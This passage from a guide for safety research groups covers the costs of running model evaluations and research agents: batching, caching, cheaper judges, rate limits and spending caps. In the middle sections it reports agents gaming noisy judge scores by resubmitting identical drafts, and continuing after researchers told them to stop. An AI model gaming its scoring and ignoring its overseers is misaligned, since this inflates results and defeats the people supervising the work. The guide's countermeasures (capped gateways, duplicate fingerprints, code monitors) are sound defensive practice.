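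The costs in the main text, from $2.21 to $12.67 depending on the agent, are totals for many tasks. The averages per task range from 15 to 84 cents. Dividing the totals by the averages gives about 15 tasks, but Wang and colleagues say the totals are for their core set of 30. If so, the true averages are half as large. The lowest figure, for OpenAI's Codex, is an estimate that assumes three input tokens for every output token. Agents usually read far more than that for each token they write (the web-search agents in the previous section read 46), so the estimate is probably too high.

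The agents were cheap but unreliable. The best of them, Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4, scored an average of 46.7 out of 100 for agreement with the published findings. On the question about models recognising tests, its three runs averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect runs and one complete failure would give. On a question about racial bias in medical predictions, no agent removed the existing clues to race from the patients' notes, so none had a proper baseline. Three runs at 84 cents each cost $2.52, so a group can easily afford to repeat a study of this size. But more runs wouldn't have revealed the missing baseline, because all the agents made the same mistake.

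These experiments took place mainly in August 2025, and current agents are more capable. They are also more capable than the agents in *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), which tried to improve on methods from published machine-learning papers. Each run had one GPU, 12 to 24 hours and an API budget of $10 to $20. An agent running on GPT-5 beat the existing methods in one of 15 runs. The 15 runs had a combined API budget of $150 to $300, so the one success cost at most that much in API calls, including the failed runs. A group should divide the cost of a run by the expected success rate before comparing the cost of agents with that of people.

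In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on 36 engineering and research tasks lasting between 2 and 12 hours, with three runs per task. The estimated mean cost of a run was $3.90 for LongCat-2.0, $16.50 for GPT-5.5 and $89.90 for Claude Opus 4.7. The estimates use public prices without caching discounts, so actual bills could be much lower.

The most expensive agent had the best average score, 0.739 out of 1. The best of three GPT-5.5 runs averaged 0.772, and three such runs cost $49.50, little more than half the price of one Opus run. Running an agent three times and keeping the best result works only if the group can tell which result is best. Li and colleagues had a program that scored every result, but a study of whether a model deceives people may have no such check.

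The whole evaluation used about $100,000 of inference. The 756 runs in the main comparison would have cost only $68,000 even if every model had been as expensive as Opus. Much of the rest presumably went on further comparisons, such as testing whether agents benefit from records of earlier work. Those records helped some models and misled others. Memory files save tokens but pose the same risk, since they can carry a wrong conclusion into the next session.

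The setup in *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) most closely resembles an outside group's situation. Agents had three hours to design a test of at least 100 questions that would rank hosted models in the same order as larger, established tests. Each agent had $100 for its own inference and another $100 to try out questions on other models. Zhang and colleagues then ran the finished tests on 13 models under a further cap of $120. The best test ordered about 75% of model pairs correctly. Only four of the eight tests that completed the assessment beat a simple sample of public questions on this measure, so it's worth comparing an agent's design with a cheap alternative before paying to run it at scale.

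| Study | Work | Reported cost or cap | Cost per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Nine agents, 800 hours in all | $18,000, including computing | $22 |
| Chen and colleagues | Five agents, up to 48 hours | Up to $960 of inference | $4 |
| Wang and colleagues | One finding, usually within an hour | $0.15 to $0.84 | Not reported |
| Garikaparthi and colleagues | One task, 12 to 24 hours | Budget of $10 to $20 | Under $2 |
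| Li and colleagues, Opus 4.7 | One task, 2 to 12 hours | $89.90 without caching discounts | About $7 to $45 |
| Zhang and colleagues | One test design, 3 hours | Cap of $100 for the agent's inference | Up to $33 |

The hourly rates are approximate because they are partly calculated from the time limits, and they vary too much to give a standard price for an agent. A group could start by assuming $4 an hour, then run one agent on the real task for two or three hours and use the rate it measures instead. Some groups run agents on flat-rate subscription plans, where the price per hour depends on how much of the plan they use.

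### How agents enlarge the experiment bill

A person who has to write and run every variant of an experiment usually tries only a few. The agents in the August study tried about 150 variants per run. In automated alignment runs by Arcadia Impact, an AI safety research organisation, teams of four to six Claude agents produced a couple of hundred submissions in about 16 hours.

Testing this many variants quickly becomes expensive when each one needs API calls. Suppose five agents are looking for a system prompt that makes Opus 5.5 admit its mistakes more often, and they score each prompt on 1,000 graded replies. At the price given earlier, 2.9 cents per graded reply, scoring one prompt costs $29. Testing 150 prompts would cost $4,350, more than four times as much as 48 hours of inference for the agents themselves.

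Some of those submissions may contain nothing new. In one of Arcadia Impact's runs, agents had to gather evidence for a blog post, and judge models scored each draft. The agents noticed that the same text could score 5.75 once and 3.0 another time. They began resubmitting identical drafts, hoping for a lucky score, and after about 150 submissions the post had barely changed. They resumed doing this after researchers told them to try something new, and again after the researchers changed the scoring. The same thing happened in a second run with a different model. Arcadia Impact acknowledges that the task, which asked the agents to argue for a fixed conclusion, may have encouraged the behaviour. But one agent on a more conventional training task also submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row, and Chen and colleagues found agents resubmitting unchanged methods.

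If scores are normally distributed around the true value, the best of ten submissions of the same system prompt will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average, and the best of 100 about 2.5. For a rate near 50% measured on 1,000 independent replies, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points. An agent could therefore submit one prompt 100 times, spend $2,900, and report a false improvement of about four percentage points. The same bias arises when an agent tests 100 different prompts in good faith and all of them work equally well.

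Agents also influence the price of each test. Zhang and colleagues found that an agent running on Grok 4.7 designed a test with 107 questions that cost $8.63 to run on all 13 models. An agent running on Claude Fable 5 designed one with 118 questions, which had cost $118.02 when it reached the spending cap. GPT-5.5's answers cost $1.59 on the first test and $26.55 on the second. The first test used short answers that a program could check, while the second allowed long answers, and a judge model graded some of them at extra cost. The cheaper test also ranked the models more accurately than any other in the study. Some behaviours appear only in long answers, so short ones don't suit every safety study, but an agent may choose an expensive format when a cheap one would do.

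### Keeping agents within a budget

Zhang and colleagues pay for the agents' inference from one account and for the target and judge from another, which is a good model for a small group. Separate accounts protect the money for the experiment if an agent spends too long rereading its own notes, and the money for analysis if it launches too many tests. They also give the group a record of both costs, which it can use to plan the next study.

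Each account needs a hard cap, enforced by software that the agent can't change. Arcadia Impact's attempts to stop the resubmissions show that an instruction in the prompt isn't enough. The usual method is to send every call through a gateway, a program that holds the API key, records the cost, and refuses calls once the account reaches its cap. Before each call, the gateway should set aside the most the call could cost. A request to Opus 5.5 with 1,500 input tokens and a limit of 4,000 output tokens could cost 8.6 cents, even if the average is 2.2 cents. Otherwise, thousands of parallel calls could start when spending is just below the cap and push it well above.

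A spending cap alone can waste money by stopping a test before it finishes. The test that the Fable 5 agent designed had produced only 20 of its 39 scores when it reached the limit. The gateway can help prevent this by requiring a pilot before each sweep and blocking the sweep unless its projected cost fits within the budget. It can also hold any sweep projected to cost more than a set amount, perhaps $100, until a person approves it.

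To control resubmissions, the scoring program can store a fingerprint of each submission and return the old score for identical copies. This costs nothing and removes the reward for resubmitting them. An agent can still get a new score by changing a comma, so each agent also needs a quota of paid scores. Once the search ends, the group should score the few best candidates again on new prompts and report only those results.

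A quota limits spending more reliably than it limits cheating. Wen and colleagues found that caps on submissions suppressed their agents' tricks only when the caps were very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under looser caps, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. Chen and colleagues added a check in which monitor models read each method's code and description before the evaluator would score it. If a review takes 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, it costs 10 cents on Opus 5.5, so reviewing 150 methods twice each would cost $30. Arcadia Impact's researchers sometimes copy an agent's conversation mid-run and ask the copy what its goal is. With a history of 150,000 tokens, that costs about 60 cents before caching discounts. The agent could lie, but some have openly said they were resubmitting work to get a better score.

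Time limits also save money. In the tests by Garikaparthi and colleagues, agents made little progress after about nine hours, and the August study stopped agents when their scores levelled off. If five agents costing $4 an hour each level off after nine hours, running them for the full 48 would add $780 for little benefit.

### A combined budget

The two estimates can now go into one budget:

total = agents × hours × hourly rate + graded replies × cost per graded reply + retries.

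Suppose a group wants five agents to design and run the 200,000-call study of how often Opus 5.5 conceals its mistakes. The agents work for 48 hours and test 40 designs, each in a pilot of 200 graded replies. The group then runs the best design in full and allows 10% for retries.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' inference | 5 agents × 48 hours × $4 | $960 |
| Pilots | 40 × 200 graded replies × 2.9 cents | $232 |
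| Full sweep | 200,000 graded replies × 2.9 cents | $5,800 |
| Retries | 10% of the pilots and sweep | $603 |
| Total | | $7,595 |

The experiments account for 87% of the budget and the agents for 13%. Switching to agents at half the price would save $480, while halving the number of replies in the sweep would save almost $3,200. Requiring pilots saves far more in this budget than any choice of agent could. If the agents instead ran all 40 designs as full sweeps, the experiments would cost $232,000 before retries, and the agents would account for less than half a percent of the total.

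Small studies can spend more on agents than on experiments. An agent costs $4 an hour, as much as about 140 graded replies, so the 240 agent-hours in the table cost as much as 33,000 replies. A study that needs only a few thousand replies but keeps five agents busy for two days will spend most of its money on the agents. With 40-turn conversations at $3.68 each, the experiments cost more than the agents if the study runs slightly more than one conversation per agent-hour.

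The hourly rate is the least certain number in the table. At $20 an hour, which is within the range for Opus 4.7 without caching discounts, the agents would cost $4,800, or 42% of a total of $11,435. The table also leaves out the cost of having people check the work. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, ten hours of a researcher's time would cost $1,500, more than the five agents cost at the original rate.

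## Lowering the bill with discounts and cheaper designs

The combined budget for the concealment study was $7,595, with every experimental call at list price. A group can cut much of that without changing the experiment by accepting slower replies and using discounts for text the provider has already processed. Changing the design can save more, but it usually changes what the group can conclude from the result.

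### Batch processing

Batch processing lets a customer send a large set of requests together and collect the answers later at a reduced price. Anthropic's *Batch processing* lists a 50% discount on both input and output. Most batches finish within an hour, and any requests still waiting after 24 hours expire. OpenAI's *Batch API* offers the same discount with a 24-hour window, though OpenAI says batches often finish sooner. Google also charges half price and may take up to 24 hours.

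The cost of the 200,000-call sweep falls from $5,800 to $2,900. The sweep needs at least two rounds, because the judge can't start until the target has replied, and a third if some verdicts are badly formatted. Each round will probably take about an hour, but could take a day.

Anthropic accepts at most 100,000 requests or 256 megabytes per batch. At four characters per token, the target's prompts come to about 1.2 gigabytes, so the researcher also has to split the sweep into at least five batches. She should mix the system prompts within each one. More requests may expire when demand is high, and if one batch held every call for a single system prompt, that condition could lose far more data than the others. Anthropic doesn't charge for expired requests, so she can send them again.

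Batching doesn't change the model or the prompt, so the results should be as valid as those from live calls. Refusals also stay in the data as refusals, because Anthropic's setting for passing refused requests to another Claude model doesn't work in batches. The main drawback is weaker control over spending. A customer can cancel a submitted batch but not edit it, and Anthropic warns that batches can run slightly over a spending limit.

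Batch discounts are less useful for conversations, because each prompt depends on the previous reply. A researcher could run 1,000 40-turn conversations at the same time, with one turn from each in every batch. This would halve the cost from $3,680 to $1,840, but would take 40 hours if each batch took an hour. Research agents have the same problem, and Anthropic excludes its hosted agent sessions from the batch discount.

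OpenAI and Google sell a second half-price service, called Flex, that works for conversations. The customer makes ordinary live calls but waits longer for each reply. Google aims to answer in 1 to 15 minutes, so 40 turns would take 40 minutes to 10 hours. OpenAI offers Flex on a limited set of models and recommends it for model evaluations, among other uses. Both companies run it on capacity that may not be available at busy times. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory that passes its users' requests on to OpenAI's Flex, warns them that OpenAI may decline some calls under heavy load. The researcher's program therefore needs to wait and retry, and the researcher should check that no experimental condition has lost more calls than the others. Anthropic's price list has no equivalent.

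### Prompt caching

Before a model writes a reply, it processes the prompt and computes internal values for each token. Prompt caching stores those values so that a later request with the same opening can reuse them. OpenAI explains that the cache holds the processed prompt and the model still generates a new response. Ten replies to a cached prompt are therefore ten separate samples, as they would be without caching.

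With prompt caching, providers charge one price to store text (a write) and a much lower price to reuse it (a read). Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a write at 1.25 times the ordinary input price if the entry lasts five minutes and 2 times the input price if it lasts an hour. A read costs 5% of the input price on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, 2.5% on Fable 5.2, and 10% on most other Claude models. The five-minute cache therefore saves money the first time a call reuses the text. On Opus 5.5, sending the same text twice with this cache costs 1.30 times the price of sending it once uncached, compared with 2 times without caching.

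Each use of a cache entry renews its five-minute lifetime at no extra charge. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the five minutes start when a request begins, so if a reply takes four minutes to write, the next request has about one minute to start. OpenAI keeps entries for at least 30 minutes by default on its recent models and offers 12-hour caching for 2.5 times the input price. Cache reads on GPT-6.2 Astra cost 5% of the input price, as on Opus 5.5.

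The shared text must also meet a minimum length, which is 1,024 tokens on OpenAI's recent models, 512 on Opus 5.5 and 4,096 on the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic doesn't return an error when a prompt is too short, so a group comparing several generations of Claude could lose the discount on some of them without noticing. The token counts returned with each reply show whether caching worked.

Suppose each of the five system prompts in the sweep is 1,000 tokens long. Since the system prompt comes first, every target call can read 1,000 of its 1,500 input tokens from the cache. Anthropic multiplies the caching and batch discounts, so these tokens cost $20 instead of $400 at batch prices. This cuts the sweep from $2,900 to $2,520, before the charges for writing to the cache. If the judge's prompts all open with a 1,000-token rubric, caching it saves another $190.

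Some calls in a batch will miss the cache. A cache entry becomes available only once the first reply has started, so calls that begin together all miss it. In a live sweep, the researcher can send one call, wait for its reply to start, and then send the rest. She can't do this in a batch, because Anthropic processes the requests in parallel and in any order. Entries may also expire before later requests run. Anthropic reports that cache hit rates for batch requests typically range from 30% to 98%.

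The difference in hit rate matters because Anthropic charges for a cache write every time a request misses. At a hit rate of 98%, caching the system prompts saves $370 of the sweep's $2,900 cost. At 30% it saves only $44, and below about 21% it makes the sweep more expensive.

The researcher can also lose the discount by marking the wrong part of the prompt. Anthropic's automatic setting stores everything up to the end of the last message. This suits a conversation, but in a sweep the last message varies, so she could pay to store thousands of prompts that no later call reuses. She can avoid this by marking the end of the system prompt and keeping anything that varies, such as a date, after it.

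Caching saves far more on a conversation than on a single-turn sweep because a conversation resends so much text. In the 40-turn example, the API writes each turn's 1,000 new tokens to the cache once and reads them back in every later turn. The writes cost $0.20, the reads $0.16 and the output $0.40, for a total of about $0.76, compared with $3.68 at list price. A thousand of these conversations would cost $756, less than half of what they would cost with batch processing alone.

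The saving is even larger for a research agent. Caching cuts the cost of the 150-call session described earlier from $58.20 to about $5.15. Splitting that session into five shorter ones saved almost $35 at list prices, but saves only about $1.30 with caching. The agent can therefore keep more of its history without adding much to the bill, as long as it keeps working. If it waits 20 minutes for an experiment to finish, its five-minute cache entries expire, and storing a 150,000-token history again costs 75 cents, compared with 3 cents to read it from the cache.

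| Example on Claude models | List price | Batch processing only | Caching only, if every possible read succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep of 200,000 graded replies | $5,800 | $2,900 | $5,040 |
| 1,000 conversations of 40 turns | $3,680 | $1,840 | $756 |
| One agent session of 150 calls | $58.20 | Not practical | $5.15 |

Caching doesn't change the results unless the researcher rewrites her prompts to qualify for it. OpenAI points out that lengthening a short opening to 1,024 tokens so it can be cached can be cheaper than resending it uncached. On GPT-6.2 Astra, a 300-token system prompt costs $96 over 40,000 calls, while the same prompt padded to 1,024 tokens and cached costs about $16. But the extra text may change how the target behaves, and the $80 saved doesn't justify studying a different prompt. Lengthening the judge's rubric is safer, and a few more worked examples there may even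 improve the grading.

### Running fewer calls on the expensive model

A group can do much of its debugging on a small model. With the sweep's token counts, 10,000 replies cost $5.50 on Claude Haiku 5.5 and $220 on Opus 5.5. Test runs on Haiku will reveal missing text, broken code and scenarios that make no sense. They can't show how often Opus conceals mistakes or how long its replies will be, so the group still needs a short pilot on Opus. Good behavior from Haiku also isn't enough reason to drop a scenario.

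Improvements made on a cheap model sometimes carry over to a more expensive one. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) had AI agents forecast 330 news events from the first three months of 2026, with access only to articles published up to each simulated day. They improved the agents' tools and instructions by testing them on DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, with questions from 2025. The same setup later brought Claude Opus 4.6's stated probabilities closer to what happened.

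The researcher could also save calls by stopping once the answer is clear. Detecting a difference of two percentage points takes 9,800 independent calls per arm and costs about $570, but most of those calls are unnecessary if the real difference is ten points. The researcher could divide the sweep into five equal batches and test for a difference after each one.

She can't use the usual 5% threshold for every test, though, because testing five times would raise the risk of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. A standard method, the Pocock correction, lowers the threshold to about 1.6% for each test. To keep the same chance of detecting a two-point difference, she also has to raise the maximum sample by about 23%, to 12,050 calls per arm. If the true difference is ten points, she would almost certainly stop after the first batch, having spent $140. If there is no difference, she would probably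 run all five batches and spend $700. Repeated testing is therefore worth using when large effects are plausible, but not when she expects to find nothing.

Each batch should contain new scenarios rather than more replies to the old ones. Stopping early tends to exaggerate the size of an effect, because lucky results cross the threshold sooner. A group that needs an accurate estimate can run another batch of fixed size and report its result separately.

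Early stopping works especially well if the researcher only needs to know whether a behaviour ever occurs. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the first case will appear after 1,000 replies on average. Those replies cost $29, compared with $870 to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. She can stop once a person has confirmed that case, which shows that the behaviour exists but gives only a very rough idea of its rate.

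### Using part of a test

Running only part of an existing test reduces the cost proportionally but makes the score less precise. If a model would get 50% on a test of 1,000 questions, its score on a random 100 of them will be within about nine points of 50% 95% of the time. That precision is enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but not to compare two similar ones.

Recent results are consistent with this. In *FutureSim*, the ranking of the agents stayed the same when Goel and colleagues counted only the questions that every agent had answered. There were at most about 121 of these, because one agent answered just 36.7% of all the questions. But the study compared only five agents, and their scores were far apart. The best agent-designed test from Zhang and colleagues used 107 questions to rank 13 models, and it ordered only about three quarters of the pairs of models correctly.

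The *FutureSim* results suggest that choosing questions carefully can do better than sampling at random. The top four models all got the same 229 questions wrong and the same 33 right, so the other 68 questions account for every difference in accuracy between them. A test with only those 68 questions would rank the four models by accuracy exactly as the full test does, at about a fifth of the length.

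Picking the 68 questions required first running all 330. The selection also depends on those four models. A stronger model might correctly answer some of the 229 questions that all four got wrong, but its score on the short test would not reflect this. The same selection would be more dangerous in a safety test, because a group that drops every scenario in which current models behave well can no longer see a new model fail in one of them. A short test is reasonable for comparing many prompts or settings, but the final measurement on a new model needs the full range of scenarios.

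Researchers can reuse stored transcripts instead of making new calls to the target model. If a researcher later wants to know whether Opus blamed the user when it concealed a mistake, she can grade the 200,000 saved replies for $700 at batch prices. If she first noticed a pattern in those transcripts, she should treat it as a hypothesis and test it on new ones. She also needs to keep her own copy of the replies, since Anthropic makes batch results available for only 29 days and OpenAI deletes them after 30 by default.

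A researcher can also reuse a saved conversation as the starting point for several tests. Suppose she wants to compare ten different final messages at the end of a 40-turn conversation. Running the conversation ten times costs $7.56 with caching. Running it once and then trying the other nine endings from turn 39 costs about 96 cents. But all ten replies depend on one history, so she still needs many histories before she can generalise.

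### Cheaper judges

Grading the standing sweep with Haiku 5.5 instead of Sonnet 5.5 would cut the grading cost from $1,400 to $70, or to $35 with batch processing. Combining the cheaper grader with batch prices and fully cached system prompts would lower the cost of the whole sweep from $5,800 to about $1,855.

A cheap model can be a reliable judge on a narrow task. Goel and colleagues used DeepSeek V3.2 to check whether forecasts named the correct outcome, and paid less than $50 for over 10,000 checks. Deciding whether a model has concealed a mistake takes more judgement, so a researcher should first check the judge's decisions against human ones on her own data.

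Suppose she does this and finds that Haiku catches 90% of real concealments and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. If the true rates under two system prompts are 20% and 10%, the judge will flag about 22% and 13.5% of replies. The difference shrinks from 10 points to 8.5, and detecting it takes about 60% more replies than with a perfect judge. The sweep would then cost about $7,140 at list prices, more than the original Sonnet version. Sonnet makes mistakes too, so the researcher needs to test both judges on the same labelled replies. Haiku is cheaper only if it requires less than about 30% more replies than Sonnet.

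If the judge makes the same kinds of mistake under every condition, the researcher can correct for them. With a catch rate of s and a false-flag rate of f, an observed rate of q implies a true rate of

p = (q − f) ÷ (s − f).

The correction fails if she uses one pair of error rates for every condition when the rates actually differ. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of honest replies under one system prompt and 8% under another, the results will show a difference of up to three points where none exists. A larger sweep would only make that false finding look more certain. She therefore needs human labels from every condition, and the labelers shouldn't know which condition a reply came from.

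Those labels can cost more than the cheap judge saves. If she labels 100 replies from each of the five system prompts, at a minute per reply, the work takes just over eight hours. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid researchers, that is about $1,250, while switching from Sonnet to Haiku saves $665 at batch prices. But a careful study needs a similar check on Sonnet, so it would have most of this expense with either judge. The group can also reuse the labels in later studies with the same rubric and similar replies.

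A compromise is to have Haiku grade every reply and Sonnet regrade the ones Haiku flags. If Haiku flags a tenth of the replies, the two judges together cost $210 at list prices. Regrading removes many false alarms but doesn't catch the concealments Haiku misses, so a person or a stronger model should also read a random sample of the replies Haiku passed.

### Open-weight substitutes

Replacing the target model saves the most money but also changes the study the most. At the price Liu and colleagues used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, running the target for the sweep would cost about $1,030, compared with $2,200 for Opus 5.5 in a batch. A group that runs an open-weight model on rented machines also avoids the developer's usage caps, and it can keep the exact weights and repeat the study later, even if the developer withdraws its service. A group that buys access from a hosting company is still subject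 to that company's limits.

But the result is for DeepSeek's model, and open-weight models can behave very differently from the best closed ones. In *FutureSim*, GPT-5.5 got about 25% of the forecasts right, the highest score. With their recommended software, the open-weight models did worse on the main scoring rule than an agent that made no forecasts. Some of this gap came from the setup, since they beat that agent when they used the tools and instructions that Goel and colleagues had developed. DeepSeek V4 Pro revised almost every forecast, while GLM 5.1 made fewer revisions than any other model, so researchers studying how models respond to new evidence would have reached different conclusions depending on which model they used.

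Substituting a cheaper model makes sense when the researcher wants to develop a method or test a claim about language models in general. For a claim about Opus, she could run the whole sweep on DeepSeek and then a random tenth of it on Opus, where the 20,000 target replies would cost $220 in a batch. If the effect appears in both models, she has some evidence that it is general. If it appears only in DeepSeek, it may not apply to Opus, though a sample of that size could miss a small effect. An open-weight model can also serve as the judge or the research agent without changing which model is being studied, provided it does the job well enough.

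### Subscription plans

Developers also sell coding plans, which let a customer use a model through a program such as Claude Code or Codex for a fixed monthly fee. Goel and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on plans that cost roughly $220 a month each. They guessed that the same experiments could have cost up to about ten times as much through the API.

That guess is hard to check because the cost depends on caching. One GPT-5.5 run lasted 3,700 turns and used 12.4 million tokens, not counting the times the program resent them. If each turn carried an average history of 100,000 tokens, the input for one run would cost about $1,480 without caching and $136 with nearly perfect caching, at Opus 5.5's current prices. Goel and colleagues ran each model three times, which would bring the input cost to between about $410 and $4,440. Ten times one month's fee is $2,200, which is within that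 range, but a group with good caching might save much less by choosing a plan.

Fixed-fee subscription plans suit the research agent better than the model being studied. The provider's program adds its own instructions and tools, so an experiment run through it measures the model and the program together. This can change the results substantially. Opus 4.6, for example, made better-calibrated forecasts outside the standard Claude Code setup. Plans also limit use, so an agent that reaches the limit may have to stop partway through a study.

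A group also needs to check whether its plan permits the work. A published study may have used coding plans, but that doesn't show that the provider allows automated research on them, and permission to use a coding program interactively may not cover a script that runs it day and night. The group should read the current terms on automated use and account sharing, and ask the provider in writing if they are unclear. Until it has an answer, it should budget for the agents at API prices so that the study can continue if the provider closes the account.

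## Working within rate limits and spending caps

A group can have enough money for a study and still be unable to run it, because providers limit how fast an account can use a model and how much it can spend each month. For the 200,000-call sweep, the monthly spending cap is by far the bigger obstacle. On Anthropic's lowest standard tier, the rate limits would let the target model answer every call within a working day, but the spending cap would stretch the calls over most of a year.

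### How rate limits work

Anthropic sets three rate limits for each model: requests per minute, input tokens per minute and output tokens per minute. A program that exceeds any one of them gets an error. The limits apply to the whole organisation, so creating more API keys doesn't raise them. A lab that joins its university's existing account may get higher limits than it would alone, but it has to share them.

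Anthropic enforces these limits with a method called a token bucket, where a "token" is a unit of allowance rather than a piece of text. The bucket refills at a steady rate of r units a minute and holds at most B units. Each request takes out what it uses, and the API refuses requests when too little is left. After t minutes without use, a bucket that held L units holds the smaller of B and L + rt.

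Because the allowance refills continuously, a program should spread its calls evenly over time. Anthropic warns that it might enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one per second, so if a program sends all 60 at once, most of them may fail. To sustain a steady rate, the number of calls in progress at any time must be about the rate multiplied by the time each call takes. For example, a program making 500 calls a minute, with 20 seconds per reply, needs about 167 calls in progress.

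Input that a model reads from the cache doesn't count toward Anthropic's standard input limit, probably because the model doesn't have to process this text again and so uses little computing capacity. Text written to the cache does count. In Anthropic's example, an account with a limit of 2 million input tokens per minute and a cache hit rate of 80% could process 10 million per minute in total.

This exemption helps most with conversations. The thousand 40-turn conversations described earlier use 820 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens. At 2 million input tokens per minute, the input would take almost seven hours without caching. With perfect caching, only 40 million of those tokens count toward the limit, which takes 20 minutes. Output then takes longer than input, at 50 minutes under a limit of 400,000 tokens per minute.

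Providers also limit how quickly traffic can grow. Anthropic lets an account exceed its recent peak on a model by a fixed amount each minute, and refuses calls above that even if the account is within its other limits. OpenAI advises customers who have reached 1 million input tokens per minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, growing from 1 million to 4 million tokens per minute takes about an hour. Anthropic exempts batches from its growth limit, which is another reason to use them for a large sweep.

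### Anthropic's tiers

Anthropic's three standard tiers are Start, Build and Scale. The table gives their monthly spending caps and their rate limits for Claude Opus 5.5 in late November 2026.

| Tier | Monthly spending cap | Requests per minute | Input tokens per minute | Output tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 4,000 | 2,000,000 | 400,000 |
| Build | $1,000 | 10,000 | 5,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
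| Scale | $200,000 | 13,000 | 10,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

A new organisation may begin on an Evaluation tier with lower limits, which rise automatically as it builds a usage history. Anthropic doesn't list figures for this tier, so a new group should check its limits in its account settings before planning a study. Limits are also lower for Claude Fable 5.2, which allows a quarter as many tokens per minute as Opus 5.5 on the Start tier.

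Anthropic sharply raised its rate limits for Opus models in 2026, announcing the change in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026) dates the announcement to 6 May. According to 9to5Google's *Claude Code is getting higher usage limits, doubled for most users*, the lowest tier's limits rose to 16 times their previous level for input tokens and 10 times for output tokens. A sweep that took ten days because of the old output limit would have taken one day under the new one. Anthropic credited the increase to new computing capacity, including the whole of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. Rate limits that depend on capacity could also fall if demand outgrows it.

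### Which limit binds

A researcher can find the limit that will hold up her sweep by working out how long each one would take on its own. The slowest rate limit sets the minimum running time:

minutes = the largest of (calls ÷ requests per minute), (input tokens ÷ input limit) and (output tokens ÷ output limit).

The spending cap adds a separate condition:

months = cost ÷ monthly cap.

The 200,000 calls to Opus 5.5 use 300 million input tokens and 160 million output tokens, and cost $4,400 at list price.

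| Limit | Start | Build | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 50 minutes | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Input tokens | 2.5 hours | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| Output tokens | 6.7 hours | 2.7 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Spending cap | 8.8 months | 4.4 months | 2% of one month's cap |

The output limit is the most restrictive of the three rate limits on every tier. On Start, it allows 500 of these calls a minute, at a total cost of $11 a minute. The account would reach its spending cap after about 45 minutes, with 22,700 of the 200,000 calls complete. The judge runs on a different model with its own rate limits, so it can grade replies while the target is still running. But grading costs another $1,400, which counts toward the same cap and brings the total to almost a year's allowance.

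The mismatch is even larger for an account that uses its full input and output rates on Opus 5.5. On Start, it would spend $16 a minute and reach the cap in 31 minutes. On Build, it would spend $40 a minute and reach the cap in 25 minutes, because the token rates are two and a half times as high as on Start but the cap is only twice as high. On Scale, it would spend $80 a minute and reach the cap in about 42 hours.

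A group on one of the lower tiers therefore gains little from sending calls faster and more from making them cheaper, because Anthropic sets the cap in dollars. At list prices, $500 buys about 17,200 graded replies, slightly fewer than the 19,600 needed to detect a difference of two percentage points between independent samples. The same money buys about 34,500 replies in batches, or about 54,000 if the group also uses caching and the cheaper judge.

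The cost of running research agents also counts toward the cap. Five agents at $4 an hour each would reach the Start cap after 25 hours, about halfway through a 48-hour run, even if they launched no experiments.

Anthropic resets the cap at midnight UTC on the first day of each month, so an account on Build that had spent nothing else could run the $1,855 version of the sweep in two days, the last of one month and the first of the next. Spreading the $4,400 sweep over nine months would work poorly, because the developer might replace the model before the sweep ended. A researcher who has to split a sweep should include every experimental condition in each part, so that a change in the model or its safeguards doesn't look like an effect of the system prompt.

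### Getting a higher limit

Anthropic has no standard tier with a cap between $1,000 and $200,000. A group planning a $5,800 study therefore needs the Scale tier or an individual increase. It can ask for either through the "Request tier increase" option in its account settings, and Anthropic's support staff can also raise limits. Above Scale, customers arrange their limits with Anthropic and have no monthly cap.

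According to Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*, customers can request higher limits once they use at least 50% of their current ones. The article discusses only rates, so it isn't clear whether spending half the monthly cap would also qualify. If so, a group on Start could ask after spending $250. It makes sense to run pilots on the same account as the sweep, since this builds its usage history. The request can then include the tokens per call measured in the pilots, the expected cost and the dates of the study.

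Free research credits may not solve the problem, because they may count towards a group's spending cap. Anthropic defines the cap as the most an organisation can spend in a month, but its rules on spending caps don't specify whether that includes granted credits. If it does, a group on Start would need at least ten months to spend a hypothetical $5,000 grant. A group should ask about this before it accepts a grant, and request a higher cap at the same time if it needs one.

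OpenAI moves customers up a tier based on how much credit they have bought, so a grant may pay for calls without raising the limits on them. In *Still stuck in Free tier after adding credits* (Afla, 2025), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user replied that an organisation with OpenAI grants had used more than $50 of credit but was still on the free tier, and that most of its calls to GPT-5 models failed. This is one unconfirmed case, and the thread began with a fault that had left paying customers on the wrong tier. But another user explained that OpenAI recalculates the tier when a customer adds credits, and advised buying the minimum amount. A grant holder with the same problem could try a small purchase.

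Google similarly requires customers on prepaid accounts to add funds before they can use promotional credits. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026) records that Google added this rule to its documentation in June.

### How OpenAI and Google differ

The three companies set different conditions for their tiers and measure their batch queues in different units. The table compares them, using the queues for GPT-6 Astra at OpenAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at Google, whose figures date from July 2026. The last column divides the sweep's 200,000 requests or 300 million input tokens by the queue size.

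| Provider and tier | How to qualify | Monthly cap | Batch queue | Full queues needed for the sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Start | Usage history and account standing | $500 | 200,000 requests | 1 |
| Anthropic Build | Same | $1,000 | 300,000 requests | 0.7 |
| Anthropic Scale | Same | $200,000 | 500,000 requests | 0.4 |
| OpenAI Build | $5 of credit purchases | $500 | 3 million input tokens | 100 |
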